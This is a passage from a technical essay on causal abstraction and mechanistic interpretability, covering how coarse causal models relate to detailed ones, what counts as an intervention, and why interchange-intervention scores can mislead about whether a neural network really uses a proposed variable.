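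Even for the original robot, the average signal can be treated as a single cause only of speed. The robot turns one way with wheel speeds of 4 and 8 and the other way with 8 and 4, so the average, which is the same in both cases, can't explain its turns. Spirtes and Scheines give a similar medical example, in which they change their figures so that the risk of heart disease is 0.3 for both combinations of HDL and LDL that produce the middle level of total cholesterol. Total cholesterol then has a definite effect on heart disease, but not on a second disease that depends only on HDL, because the risk of that disease at the middle level is 0.2 or 0.9 depending on the combination.

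Whether many facts can be treated as one variable also depends on which interventions the analyst allows. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example in which 99 people vote on a proposal after a campaign that can run two advertisements. A coarse model with vote totals for three groups works well if the analyst changes only the advertisements. If she may also change voter 3's vote directly, no intervention in the coarse model corresponds to that change, because it affects the group's total without fixing it.

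Matching probabilities are not enough to explain a single action, as the button and door example showed. Two versions of a drug might each cure half of all patients, but not the same half. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) therefore merges versions of a treatment only if they give the same outcome for each individual. Rubenstein and colleagues do not address counterfactuals.

### A coarse model should also be simpler

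Beckers and Halpern object that exact transformations include pairs of models that nobody would call a detailed description and a summary. If the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, and the outside influences always take the same values, then a model of the weather and a model of a chess program are exact transformations of each other. The summary function only has to send every state of one model to the single state the other always ends up in.

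Another of their examples can be told with two lamps. In one model, lamp 2 copies lamp 1, and the analyst may set only lamp 1. In the other, the lamps are independent, and the analyst may only set both at once, to the same value. Each model qualifies as a transformation of the other, although only the first has an arrow from lamp 1 to lamp 2. A "coarse" model can even have an extra switch that the detailed model lacks, as long as the switch is always on.

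Beckers and Halpern add requirements step by step:

| Definition | What it adds | What it excludes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform transformation | The match must hold for any probabilities of the outside influences | The weather and the chess program |
| τ-abstraction | The summary function τ must reach every coarse state, and it alone determines which interventions match | The two lamps and the extra switch |
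| Strong τ-abstraction | Every possible intervention on the coarse model must have a detailed counterpart | Coarse variables that the analyst can only set together |
| Constructive abstraction | The detailed variables fall into separate groups, one for each coarse variable, with any leftovers ignored | Coarse variables that share parts |

The uniform transformation and the definitions after it require the two routes to agree for every setting of the outside influences, so they also cover what would have happened in a single episode.

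In a τ-abstraction, a detailed intervention matches a coarse one only if both leave exactly the same coarse states possible. For example, setting LDL to 150 leaves total cholesterol values of 200 and 250 possible. Setting the total to 200 leaves only 200 possible, and doing nothing leaves all three totals possible. Setting LDL alone therefore has no counterpart in a model that contains only the total.

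Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful kind in practice, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) still treats it as the central notion, particularly for AI models. Beckers and Halpern also conjectured that, apart from minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not. A search for tidy groups of units inside an agent may therefore fail even when a good coarse model exists.

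### Variables that cannot move separately

Beckers and Halpern also describe a square grid of 10,000 black or white pixels. One coarse variable counts the black pixels in the upper half and another counts those in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, or 2,500 pixels, so if the whole upper half is black, the left half must contain at least 2,500 black pixels. Setting one count can therefore limit the values the other can take. An analyst could avoid this by counting the black pixels separately in the upper left, upper right and lower left quarters, which don't overlap.

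Overlapping variables cause particular trouble for Halpern's definition of an actual cause, which involves changing a suspected cause while holding other variables at their actual values. Suppose the graph contains LDL, HDL and their total, and a patient has 150 of LDL and 100 of HDL. To test whether the high LDL caused the patient's illness, the definition allows the analyst to lower LDL to 100 while holding HDL at 100 and the total at 250, even though the two now add up to 200. The equations still produce an answer, but it describes a patient who couldn't exist. A graph of an agent that includes both "knows where the key is" and "knows the key is in the north corner" has the same flaw.

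Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that the world determines the equations once someone has picked the variables, but that no set of variables is objectively the right one. After a car crash, a traffic engineer may blame the design of the road, an educator the driver's poor training, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up, and each can build a correct model. Halpern and Hitchcock still expect people to defend their choices, as a lawyer must when arguing that faulty brakes caused an accident. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) warns that choosing the variables is a powerful tool that people can abuse. Showing that two variables can't vary independently is one of the better ways to challenge a model, because it doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

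### Coarse models that are nearly right

Few coarse models in science are exact. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the example of El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that affects weather around the world. The detailed model has wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points on a map. The coarse model has one variable for wind and one for temperature, and one value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño. The coarse model's predictions are informative but don't exactly match those of the detailed model.

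Beckers and colleagues measure the mismatch by following both routes, intervening then summarising and summarising then intervening, for every allowed intervention and every setting u of the outside influences. The error is the largest distance between the two results:

error = max over i and u of distance( τ(M_detailed(u, i)), M_coarse(τ_U(u), ω(i)) )

Here τ_U translates the outside influences, and the analyst may choose the translation that gives the smallest error. If the error is zero, the coarse model is a τ-abstraction.

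If both of the rewired robot's signals stay between 0 and 4, its average speed, (3a + b)/2, ranges from 0 to 8. The coarse rule "speed is twice the average signal" gives a + b instead, so its error is half the difference between the signals, or at most 2. No rule that uses only the average signal can have a smaller maximum error, because an average signal of 2 can produce any speed from 2 to 6.

The worst case may never occur. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't superheat one corner and freeze the rest, although this could give the right average. Beckers and colleagues therefore let the analyst specify how likely each detailed version of a coarse intervention is, and average the error using those probabilities. If the robot's signals never differ by more than 0.5 in practice, the rule is never off by more than 0.25. If a clinic's diet reaches a total cholesterol of 200 through high HDL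 nine times out of ten, and through high LDL otherwise, the risk after the diet is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17.

That number is useful, but it describes the clinic's diet rather than total cholesterol, and a new diet would change it. The analyst also chooses how to measure distance, so someone who only cares about the robot's speed and someone who needs to know where it will end up can reasonably disagree about how good the same coarse model is.

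### What counts as an intervention?

All these definitions assume that the analyst knows which intervention she has made. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) opens with a dialogue that shows why this is harder to know than it seems. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells him to set B to 5 and predicts that A won't be affected. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A becomes 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries other actions until he finds one that sets B to 5 and leaves A alone, and Sofia says she was right. Her prediction could not have failed, because she counted an action as an intervention on B alone only if it left A unchanged.

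Her rule is close to the usual one. An action counts as an intervention on B if it gives B the intended values, does not change how any other variable depends on its causes, and creates no new dependencies. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this rule, any causal graph that fits the observational data also passes every experiment, so Omar could have "confirmed" that B causes A just as easily. They work with causal Bayesian networks, which use conditional probabilities instead of equations, but think the same considerations apply to structural causal models.

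Could a better rule avoid the circularity? Jørgensen and colleagues list four requirements that all sound reasonable:

- **Matching:** if an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- **No double counting:** an action never counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- **Independence from the list:** whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the analyst is considering.
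- **No new dependencies:** an action that creates dependencies the graph forbids doesn't count as an intervention.

Any rule that meets all four conditions is Sofia's rule. Suppose an action counts as intervention d. The action created no forbidden dependencies, so there is some intervention b, perhaps one that changes every variable at once, for which the model predicts exactly what happened. If we add b to the list, the action counts as b by matching. It still counts as d, because adding to the list doesn't change whether an action counts as d. Double counting isn't allowed, so the predictions for d and b must be the same, and the prediction for d therefore came true. An action that counts as an intervention can therefore never prove the model wrong.

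At least one requirement has to go. Jørgensen and colleagues examine several replacement rules, including these:

- **Perfect interventions only.** The action must cut its target off from the target's usual causes. This gives up matching, because an action that only partly controls a variable no longer counts, even if its results fit.
- **Single variables.** The action must give its target the intended values and change the target's usual behaviour, but nobody checks whether it also changed something else. This allows double counting.
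- **Simplest action.** Of the actions that pass the single-variable rule, only the simplest count. This gives up both matching and the ban on double counting.

Total cholesterol shows the advantage of the perfect and single-variable rules over Sofia's rule. If a heart disease score equals 2 × LDL − HDL plus noise, in standardised units, then in observational data the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of total cholesterol. But an action that raises LDL by 1 raises the total by 1 and the score by 2. Under Sofia's rule, someone defending a model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease can say that the action must have interfered with heart disease directly. The perfect and single-variable rules don't allow that defence, so under either of them the model is wrong. The reverse model, in which heart disease causes cholesterol, also fails under the single-variable rule. It predicts that the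 total will rise by only a sixth when the score rises by 1, but raising LDL by 0.5 raises the score by 1 and the total by 0.5.

The simplest-action rule seems closest to how people ordinarily think. Someone who asks what smoking would do to their heart doesn't want a study whose participants took up smoking and vigorous exercise together. But the rule needs a measure of simplicity, and an example shows how much the choice of measure matters. An agent can go to six positions. The three on the left give rewards of +1, −1 and +1, and the three on the right give −1, +1 and −1. The agent normally picks a position at random, so going left earns +1 two thirds of the time.

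Whether making the agent go left has the same result depends on how we define the simplest action. If it is the least specific one, the agent picks at random among the three left positions, and the result is the same. If it is the one with the fewest steps, the agent goes to the middle position on the left, which is two steps away instead of three, and gets −1 every time. Jørgensen and colleagues ask only that the measure of simplicity come from outside the causal model.

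The impossibility result is less damaging than it sounds, because careful experimenters already give up matching. A drug trial's designers decide in advance what counts as taking the drug, and they don't change that definition after seeing the results. This works because everybody has a fair idea of what taking a drug involves, but few people have a comparable idea of what intervening on an agent's caution would involve.

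### Does program code settle the question?

Jørgensen and colleagues point out that causal abstraction doesn't remove the difficulty. Under causal abstraction, an analyst has set a coarse variable if she has made a matching intervention on the detailed model. But to know whether she has made that intervention, she seems to need an even more detailed model, and so on without end. Rubenstein and colleagues had already joked about this regress.

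One practical answer is to stop the regress at a level that everyone trusts. The online essay *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* suggests physics or computation as that level. Its example is *Discovering Agents*, a method that looks for agents in a system by experimenting on the system's variables. The method starts from convenient variables such as a decision and a utility, and the essay proposes that a graph of these should be an exact transformation of the full graph of the underlying computation. Jørgensen and colleagues agree that artificial neural networks are an exception to the regress, since setting one unit's activation has a clear meaning. But in a comment on the essay, a co-author of Gresele and Weichwald doubts that Pearl's framework will be a good mathematical framework for agency.

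If the agent runs as a program, the analyst can write a new number into memory and be sure that it changed. She can then run the program, summarise the result and compare it with the coarse model. But she can't try every state of a memory with a thousand on-or-off entries, so she will usually get only an estimated error for the states she sampled.

Code also doesn't guarantee that the coarse variables can be changed separately. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example that applies to a memory slot with four equally likely values, which an analyst reads as two yes-or-no facts. A coarse model with two independent facts is a valid τ-abstraction, because the only allowed interventions set the whole slot and therefore both facts. If an experimenter writes the value that means "no, no" and describes this as setting one fact to "no", she will expect the other fact to still be "yes" half the time,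 but it will always be "no".

The larger problem is that a question about an agent rarely specifies a change to the code. Even if the analyst knew the left-or-right agent's whole program, including every position and reward, "what if it had gone left?" would still have more than one answer. An engineer could make the file-managing agent more cautious by rewriting its instructions, training it further or altering its activations. The analyst can learn from the code exactly what each change does, but not which one the question was about. The safest explanation names the change. "One more check before deleting would have saved the file" is a narrower claim than "more caution would have saved the file", but an engineer can test it by adding the check and rerunning the episode.

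## Can an agent's internal state be divided into meaningful variables?

In the corridor experiment by Déletang and colleagues, agent a stored the cue in a memory layer of 128 units. The simplest causal model has three nodes, Observations → Memory → Action. This model is correct, but it would be equally correct for an agent that counts its steps or always turns left, because what such an agent has seen can affect its next action only through its memory.

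An analyst also cannot test every value of the memory. Even if each of its 128 units had only two levels, there would be 2¹²⁸ possible states, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, most of which would never arise while the agent runs.

She can avoid such unnatural states by copying the whole memory from another run. If she copies it from a run with the other cue, agent a should turn the other way. But this only confirms that the cue's effect passes through the memory, which she already knew. To learn more, she has to predict what should happen when she changes part of the memory, and then make that change.

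### Swapping one part of the state

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks get such predictions from a small algorithm that the network might be following. Like exact transformations, the test relies on the idea that matching interventions on a detailed model and a simple one should have matching effects. The test has four steps.

1. Propose an algorithm for the task, with a few named intermediate variables.
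2. Choose a part of the network's state to correspond to one of those variables.
3. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. In the base run, replace the chosen part of the state with its value from the source run, and let the network finish.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm, and compare the two answers.

The replacement in step 3 is called an interchange intervention. Its advantage is that the inserted value comes from a real run, so the analyst knows what it is supposed to mean. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between two models under matching interventions does not by itself show where the detailed model holds each variable, which is why step 2 is needed.

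*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, applies the test to the way children learn to add. The base is 17 + 25, where the carry is 1 because 7 + 5 is more than 9. The source is 30 + 47, where the carry is 0. If the algorithm adds 17 and 25 with the carry from the source, it gets 32 instead of 42. A language model that works the same way should also answer 32 when the analyst replaces the part of its state that holds the carry with the same part from the source.

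The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm adds the first two and then the third. The analyst swaps the part of the state that supposedly holds the sum of the first two. The answers in the last column are made up for illustration.

| Base | Normal answer | Source | Algorithm's answer after the swap | Network's answer after the swap |
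| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 + 3 + 4 | 9 | 5 + 2 + 8 | 7 + 4 = 11 | 11 |
| 6 + 1 + 3 | 10 | 2 + 2 + 9 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7 |
| 4 + 4 + 5 | 13 | 1 + 2 + 6 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 8 |
| 7 + 2 + 1 | 10 | 3 + 8 + 4 | 11 + 1 = 12 | 10 |

The accuracy is 3/4, or 75%. The swaps can also provide evidence against a different algorithm. If the network added the last two numbers first and the analyst had swapped that sum, the first row would have given 2 + 10 = 12.

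The choice of pairs strongly affects the score. Two random additions have the same carry about half the time, and the algorithm then predicts that the swap will change nothing. Swapping an irrelevant part of the network would pass all of those tests. Mueller and colleagues therefore choose half of their pairs so that the answer has to change, which means a swap with no effect would score only about 25%.

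*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) reports the three-number test on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that the researchers trained further until it added perfectly. In the first four of its twelve layers, they could locate each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could locate only the complete total. In the layers between, every partial sum had a middling score, and the sum of the first two numbers scored highest.

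One algorithm scored 100% in every layer. Its only intermediate variable holds the complete total, which it then outputs. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model because it makes no claim about how the network gets the total. It has the same problem as the single memory node, and it shows that an algorithm can score perfectly without explaining the network's computation.

### Variables spread over many units

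Step 2 is harder than it sounds, because a network rarely stores each fact in its own unit. Suppose an agent has two memory units. Their sum records where the key is, and their difference records how far open the door is. In the base run, the units are 3 and 1, so the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. In the source run, both units are 4, so the sum is 8 and the difference is 0.

If the analyst copies only the first unit from the source, the units become 4 and 1. The sum is then 5 and the difference is 3, so she has changed both facts without transferring either. To combine the source's sum of 8 with the base's difference of 2, she needs to set the units to 5 and 3. Neither run contained this pair of values, but the swap changes only the fact about the key.

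A variable like the sum is called a distributed variable. To swap it, the analyst changes to new coordinates using a function called the alignment map, swaps one coordinate, and changes back. In this example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the sum and the difference the new coordinates, apart from their scale. In a network with hundreds of units, nobody can guess the right rotation, so a program has to learn it.

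The standard method is distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed. It leaves the network unchanged and starts with a random rotation. The program takes a base and a source, swaps the first few rotated coordinates, and compares the network's answer with the one the algorithm predicts. It then adjusts the rotation slightly to make the predicted answer more likely, and repeats this for thousands of pairs. The analyst measures accuracy on pairs that the program didn't use for training. A later version also learns how many coordinates to swap.

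The program therefore searches for whatever rotation makes the proposed algorithm appear correct. This is a sensible way to find a variable if it exists, but it is riskier to use as a test of whether it exists.

### How well the proposed variables fit

Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of locating a variable, using language models current in 2024. The table shows the percent accuracy for the best layer of the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. "Plain units" are individual units that a program selected without any rotation. "Learned features" come from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

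| Variable | Learned rotation | Plain units | Learned features | Whole state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position of the right answer, simple multiple choice | 91 | 73 | 65 | 68 |
| Position of the right answer, school science questions | 84 | 82 | 67 | 72 |
| Continent of a city | 83 | 80 | 72 | 62 |
| Country of a city | 64 | 59 | 57 | 53 |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 65 | 58 | 55 | 45 |

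The learned rotation does best in every row, as expected, since it is the only method that uses the algorithm's answers to build its coordinates. The first row is fairly good evidence that the model works out which option is right before it retrieves that option's letter. The last row is disappointing because Mueller and colleagues found only faint signs of a carry variable in Llama 3.1, even though it answered 96% of the additions correctly, and Google's Gemma 2 scored no better than chance. The researchers suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or that it takes a form no rotation can isolate.

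*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) did no better when it looked for the carry in models that write out their arithmetic column by column. It used 64 test pairs in which exactly one digit of the answer should change, and succeeded on one pair (1.6%) for one version of the model and eight (12.5%) for the other. A network can evidently add well, and even write out the steps, without a carry that researchers can locate this way.

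A score of 70% could mean that the algorithm is roughly right for every input, or that it is exactly right for some inputs and wrong for the rest. Pîslar and colleagues assume the second and combine several algorithms, each responsible for some of the inputs, with the trivial model covering the rest. They tested this on GPT-2 small with 64 expressions in simple logic. When they required 100% accuracy, no single algorithm in the comparison covered more than about half of the expressions, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When they lowered the required accuracy to 80%, every algorithm covered all the expressions, so that threshold couldn't separate good hypotheses from bad ones.

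This approach assigns inputs to algorithms after seeing the results of the swaps, so it provides no rule for deciding which algorithm should apply to a new input. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds such a rule. It finds a large group of inputs for which nearly all swaps succeed, then trains a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to that group.

Li and colleagues' simplest example is a network that computes "(A and B) or C". Partway through the network, swapping what looked like the final answer succeeded 78% of the time, nearly always on inputs where "A and B" was false. On those inputs the answer is the same as C, so a part of the state that holds only C looks like the answer. They therefore added "A and B" as a separate variable and repeated the procedure on it. This recovered the original formula and ruled out "(A or C) and (B or C)", which gives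 the same answer for every input.

Li and colleagues also studied a language model that reads ten short statements, such as who filled which cup with which drink, and then answers a question about one of them. They hypothesized that the model looks up the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of pairs of inputs swapped correctly in both directions. The hypothesis held for the first three statements and the last one, but failed for those in the middle. When they restricted the test to new inputs that asked about one of those four statements, accuracy was 90%, and a classifier based on the model's features raised it to 98%.

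Their third example, a learned map for the language spoken in a city, is less encouraging, with an accuracy of only 14.3%. Accuracy reached about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. But swapping "English" from one English-speaking city to another shouldn't change anything, so these results are weak evidence for a language variable. Li and colleagues conclude that the map separates a few large languages but doesn't isolate language in general.

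### States the network never enters

Copying values from real runs avoids unnatural states only if the analyst copies the whole state. A state that combines parts of the base and source states may never occur in any run. For example, an agent's memory might record that it has the key and that it is in the locked room, which it can't enter without the key. Swapping only the first fact could produce a memory of being in the room without ever having had the key.

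Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping coordinates between a network's natural states normally leads to unnatural ones. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. Enough swaps will eventually produce an unnatural state unless every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the other. Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods, including learned rotations and sparse autoencoders, and found that all of them produced unnatural states.

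Some of these states are harmless. If later layers respond only to whether a number is positive, a swap that raises it to 5 does no harm, even if it normally stays below 2. Other unnatural states can activate pathways that the network doesn't use in normal operation. Such a pathway might produce the answer the algorithm predicts, and the analyst would count the swap as a success. A swap might also produce the right answer but change something else that affects behaviour only in other circumstances. An agent could then turn correctly now but make an odd decision a hundred steps later.

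Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the map's training for swaps whose results differ from natural states. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this made the resulting states more natural without lowering accuracy. They regard it as a first step, and the analyst still has to guess which of the remaining unnatural states matter.

### Any network, any algorithm

Researchers often treat a high score as proof that a network implements an algorithm, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) states this explicitly. But a theorem from the year before shows that the score can be perfect whatever the network is doing, if the analyst allows any alignment map at all. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved it under five assumptions:

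- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different states, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the same task as the network, some map makes the two match for all swaps between real inputs. The second assumption means, roughly, that each input produces a different state. A complicated enough map can therefore work out the input from the state, calculate the algorithm's variables, and place each one in its own block of coordinates, so the network doesn't have to calculate them. After a swap, the map has to convert the result back into a network state. It can use one that leads to the answer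 the algorithm predicts, because the third assumption guarantees that such a state exists.

The second and third assumptions are the most open to doubt. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers, the usual type of language model, almost certainly satisfy the second when their parameters are still random. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every output in practice.

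A map that exists might still be impossible to learn, so they also ran experiments. One used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is mentioned first or second. They tested Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved throughout training.

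With a non-linear map, itself a small neural network, the accuracy was 100% for models of every size before training, when their parameters were random and they couldn't do the task. The model with 410 million parameters begins to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex map had near-perfect accuracy at every step. The algorithm could also be aligned with the two smallest models, which never learned the task, though less accurately after training than before.

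The other main experiment used a small network that receives four items and checks whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether those two results agree. When the maps were rotations, accuracy for the intermediate results fell sharply in the third layer, which earlier work had treated as a finding about where the network stores them. With non-linear maps, the drop disappeared. The most complex map scored over 80% even on an untrained copy of the network. But for an algorithm that only stores a copy of the first item, every kind of map scored about 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps being too small.

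Analysts who allow only simple maps between a network's internal state and the proposed variables may miss variables that the network stores in a complicated form, but if they allow complicated maps, a high score is no longer evidence that the network uses those variables.

### Do simpler maps solve the problem?

The most popular reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues' own results give this some support. In the Pythia experiment, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as one would hope if the method detects something real. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify it, and a linear map's accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

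Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that nobody had yet found a variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model. But they cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that do store information this way. This is a concern for agents because many of them also have recurrent memories.

Linear maps can also appear to reveal variables that aren't there. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested an absurd rule of English that no competent model follows, that a woman takes a plural verb ("the woman are") and a man a singular one. An example with two numbers, g and n, shows how a linear map can make a model look as if it follows this rule. Let g be −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and suppose the model chooses a plural verb only when n is above 0, so g has no effect on the verb.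 Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so n is −1 for both.

A proper test would swap g while holding n fixed, and the verb would stay singular. But a linear map may use g and n − g as its coordinates, in which case the swap holds n − g fixed instead of n.

| | g | n | n − g | Verb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base: "the man" | −1 | −1 | 0 | singular |
| Source: "the woman" | +1 | −1 | −2 | singular |
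| Base after swapping g | +1 | +1 | 0 | plural |

When g becomes +1, the map has to raise n to +1 to keep n − g at 0, and the verb becomes plural. The subject's gender then appears to control the verb, but the connection is in the analyst's map, not in the model. Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can create one whenever one direction in the state separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. In the language model Pythia-1b, they found a working map for the absurd rule by allowing only slightly more freedom than a rotation.

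That result is implausible, but the same kind of map also produced an apparent carry in Llama 3.1, where rotations had failed, and a researcher could easily have reported it as a discovery. Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions that contained the supposed carry. The model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% before, and deleting two random dimensions made no difference. So swapping the values in these dimensions can change the answer, but the model's ability to add hardly depends on them. This is strong evidence but not proof, because networks sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

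A second reason to doubt both suspicious variables was that, for each one, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that controlled the output. The two directions pointed the same way when the same test was applied to a real rule, that plural subjects take plural verbs.

Another reply is to limit how much the map can stretch vectors, as well as the map's form. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) requires linear maps, both into the simpler model and back, that never make a vector longer. This would exclude the map in the table, which has to stretch some differences to push n above 0. However, rotations never lengthen vectors, and Sutter and colleagues prove that parasite features can occur even with rotations, under stricter conditions. A limit makes false discoveries rarer, but no theory determines where to set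 it. Researchers who train simple classifiers to read information out of networks argued about the same trade-off for years without settling it.

Testing a variable on new inputs helps more, but the new inputs have to differ in something that the algorithm treats as irrelevant, such as the names in a sentence. When Sutter and colleagues trained their non-linear maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on another, accuracy was low. The maps had learned something about particular names instead of a general variable for the order of the two people. An ordinary held-out test would have missed this, because the maps did well on unseen sentences that reused the training names. The parasite features also worked on inputs held back from training.

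Even testing on new inputs might not expose a parasite feature, since the separation between "man" and "woman" could carry over to "king" and "queen". Two easy checks are worth adding: deleting the variable to see whether the behaviour suffers, and fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores just as well, the score reflects the map rather than anything the network learned.

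### Starting from many small features

All of these tests need somebody to propose an algorithm first, whereas attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), start from the model's internals. Researchers train a substitute for part of a language model, built from millions of features that are each active only occasionally. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a particular city or the idea of opposites. For a single prompt, a program makes a node for every active feature, draws arrows showing how much each one contributes to the others and to the next word, and removes the weakest nodes and arrows. People then group and label the remaining features.

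This explains one particular output, so it comes closer to answering "why did the agent do that?" than an average over thousands of swaps does. The graph also shows how much is missing, because it contains an error node wherever the substitute fails to reproduce the original model. These nodes have effects but are themselves unexplained. On its own, the substitute chose the same next word as the original only about half the time, and the researchers said the graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model used information from one earlier word and not another.

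The features may not be the right variables. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, closely related features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain units. Researchers check attribution graphs by strengthening or suppressing a feature and watching the output. Grant and colleagues point out that such experiments have multiplied features by as much as 15, which could easily produce an unnatural state.

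Mueller and colleagues also tested coarser graphs, whose nodes are the network's own components. They measured the average gap between the behaviour of the graph and that of the whole network, where 0 is a perfect match and a random graph scores about 0.75. For Llama 3.1, the best method scored 0.00 on arithmetic and 0.18 on the harder science questions. These scores make small graphs look more accurate than they are, because the average covers graphs of every size and gives half of its weight to graphs that keep at least half of the network's connections. Graphs that large explain most of the network's behaviour but are no easier to read than the network itself.

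### Memory that lasts for many steps

Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks that give one answer and stop. But an agent's memory affects what it sees next, which in turn changes its memory. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, studied this loop in agents that navigate mazes and play simple video games. Each agent attempted the same task repeatedly and kept its memory when the environment reset after each attempt.

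Once an agent had worked out how to do the task, its memory settled into a closed loop and went through the same sequence of states on each attempt. This happened with three types of recurrent network and two very different training methods. If the researchers disturbed the memory or the agent's position, the memory soon returned to its loop. The loop differed between behaviours but was similar for similar behaviours.

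This suggests that a model of an agent doing a repetitive task could replace hundreds of units with two variables, one for which loop the memory is in and one for its position in that loop. But Li and colleagues don't test an algorithm that uses these variables, so the loops are a promising description but not a confirmed causal model. They also attribute the loops partly to the regular resets, so an agent doing something new each time may not have any.

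The memory's recovery also complicates interchange interventions. If a small change fades within a few steps, an analyst who makes a swap early and looks only at the final action may conclude that the variable does nothing. To test whether a direction in agent a's memory holds the cue, she should make the swap at several points along the corridor and record both how the agent walks and which way it turns.

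## What happens when a node stands for a learned procedure?

An agent's memory changes at every step, but the rule that turns memory into action, the function A in the agent loop, usually stays the same for the whole run. An ordinary structural causal model represents this rule as an equation connecting nodes rather than as a node, so the graph can't show what caused it. To explain why the agent has this rule, an analyst must make the rule a node.

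### Changing an action and changing a rule

The coin-and-door agent with the rule A = D xor U turns right (A = 1) if either the door is open (D = 1) or its coin shows 1 (U = 1), but not both. An analyst can interfere with its turning in several ways.

| What the analyst does | Equation afterwards | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sets the action | A = 1 | Turns right regardless of the door |
| Fixes the coin at 0 and keeps the rule | A = D | Turns right when the door is open |
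| Replaces the rule | A = 1 − D | Turns right when the door is shut |

The ordinary intervention, do(A = 1), sets the action. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) uses interventions that, like the one on the coin, let the action still respond to its causes. Replacing the rule is an older idea, and *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) lists such "mechanism changes" as a separate type of intervention but does not consider them further.

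If the analyst sets one action, the agent goes back to its rule at the next step. Replacing the rule changes how the agent chooses its action at every later step, and what it would do in situations this episode never reaches.

A mechanism variable is a node whose value is a function. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) attaches one to every ordinary variable to specify how that variable depends on its direct causes. It also allows arrows between mechanism variables, which most work on causality rules out by assuming that mechanisms are independent. For example, air gets colder with altitude in the same way however mountainous a country is. A learned policy breaks this assumption because training fits the policy to how the rest of the world works.

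The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The table shows the effects of changing the world, depending on whether the mouse can learn about the change.

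| Change | Can the mouse adapt? | Choice | Chance of cheese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | Right | 0.70 |
| Cheese is on the right only 10% of the time | No | Right | 0.30 |
| Cheese is on the right only 10% of the time | Yes | Left | 0.70 |
| Mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time | No | Right | 0.30 |
| Mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time | Yes | Left | 0.70 |

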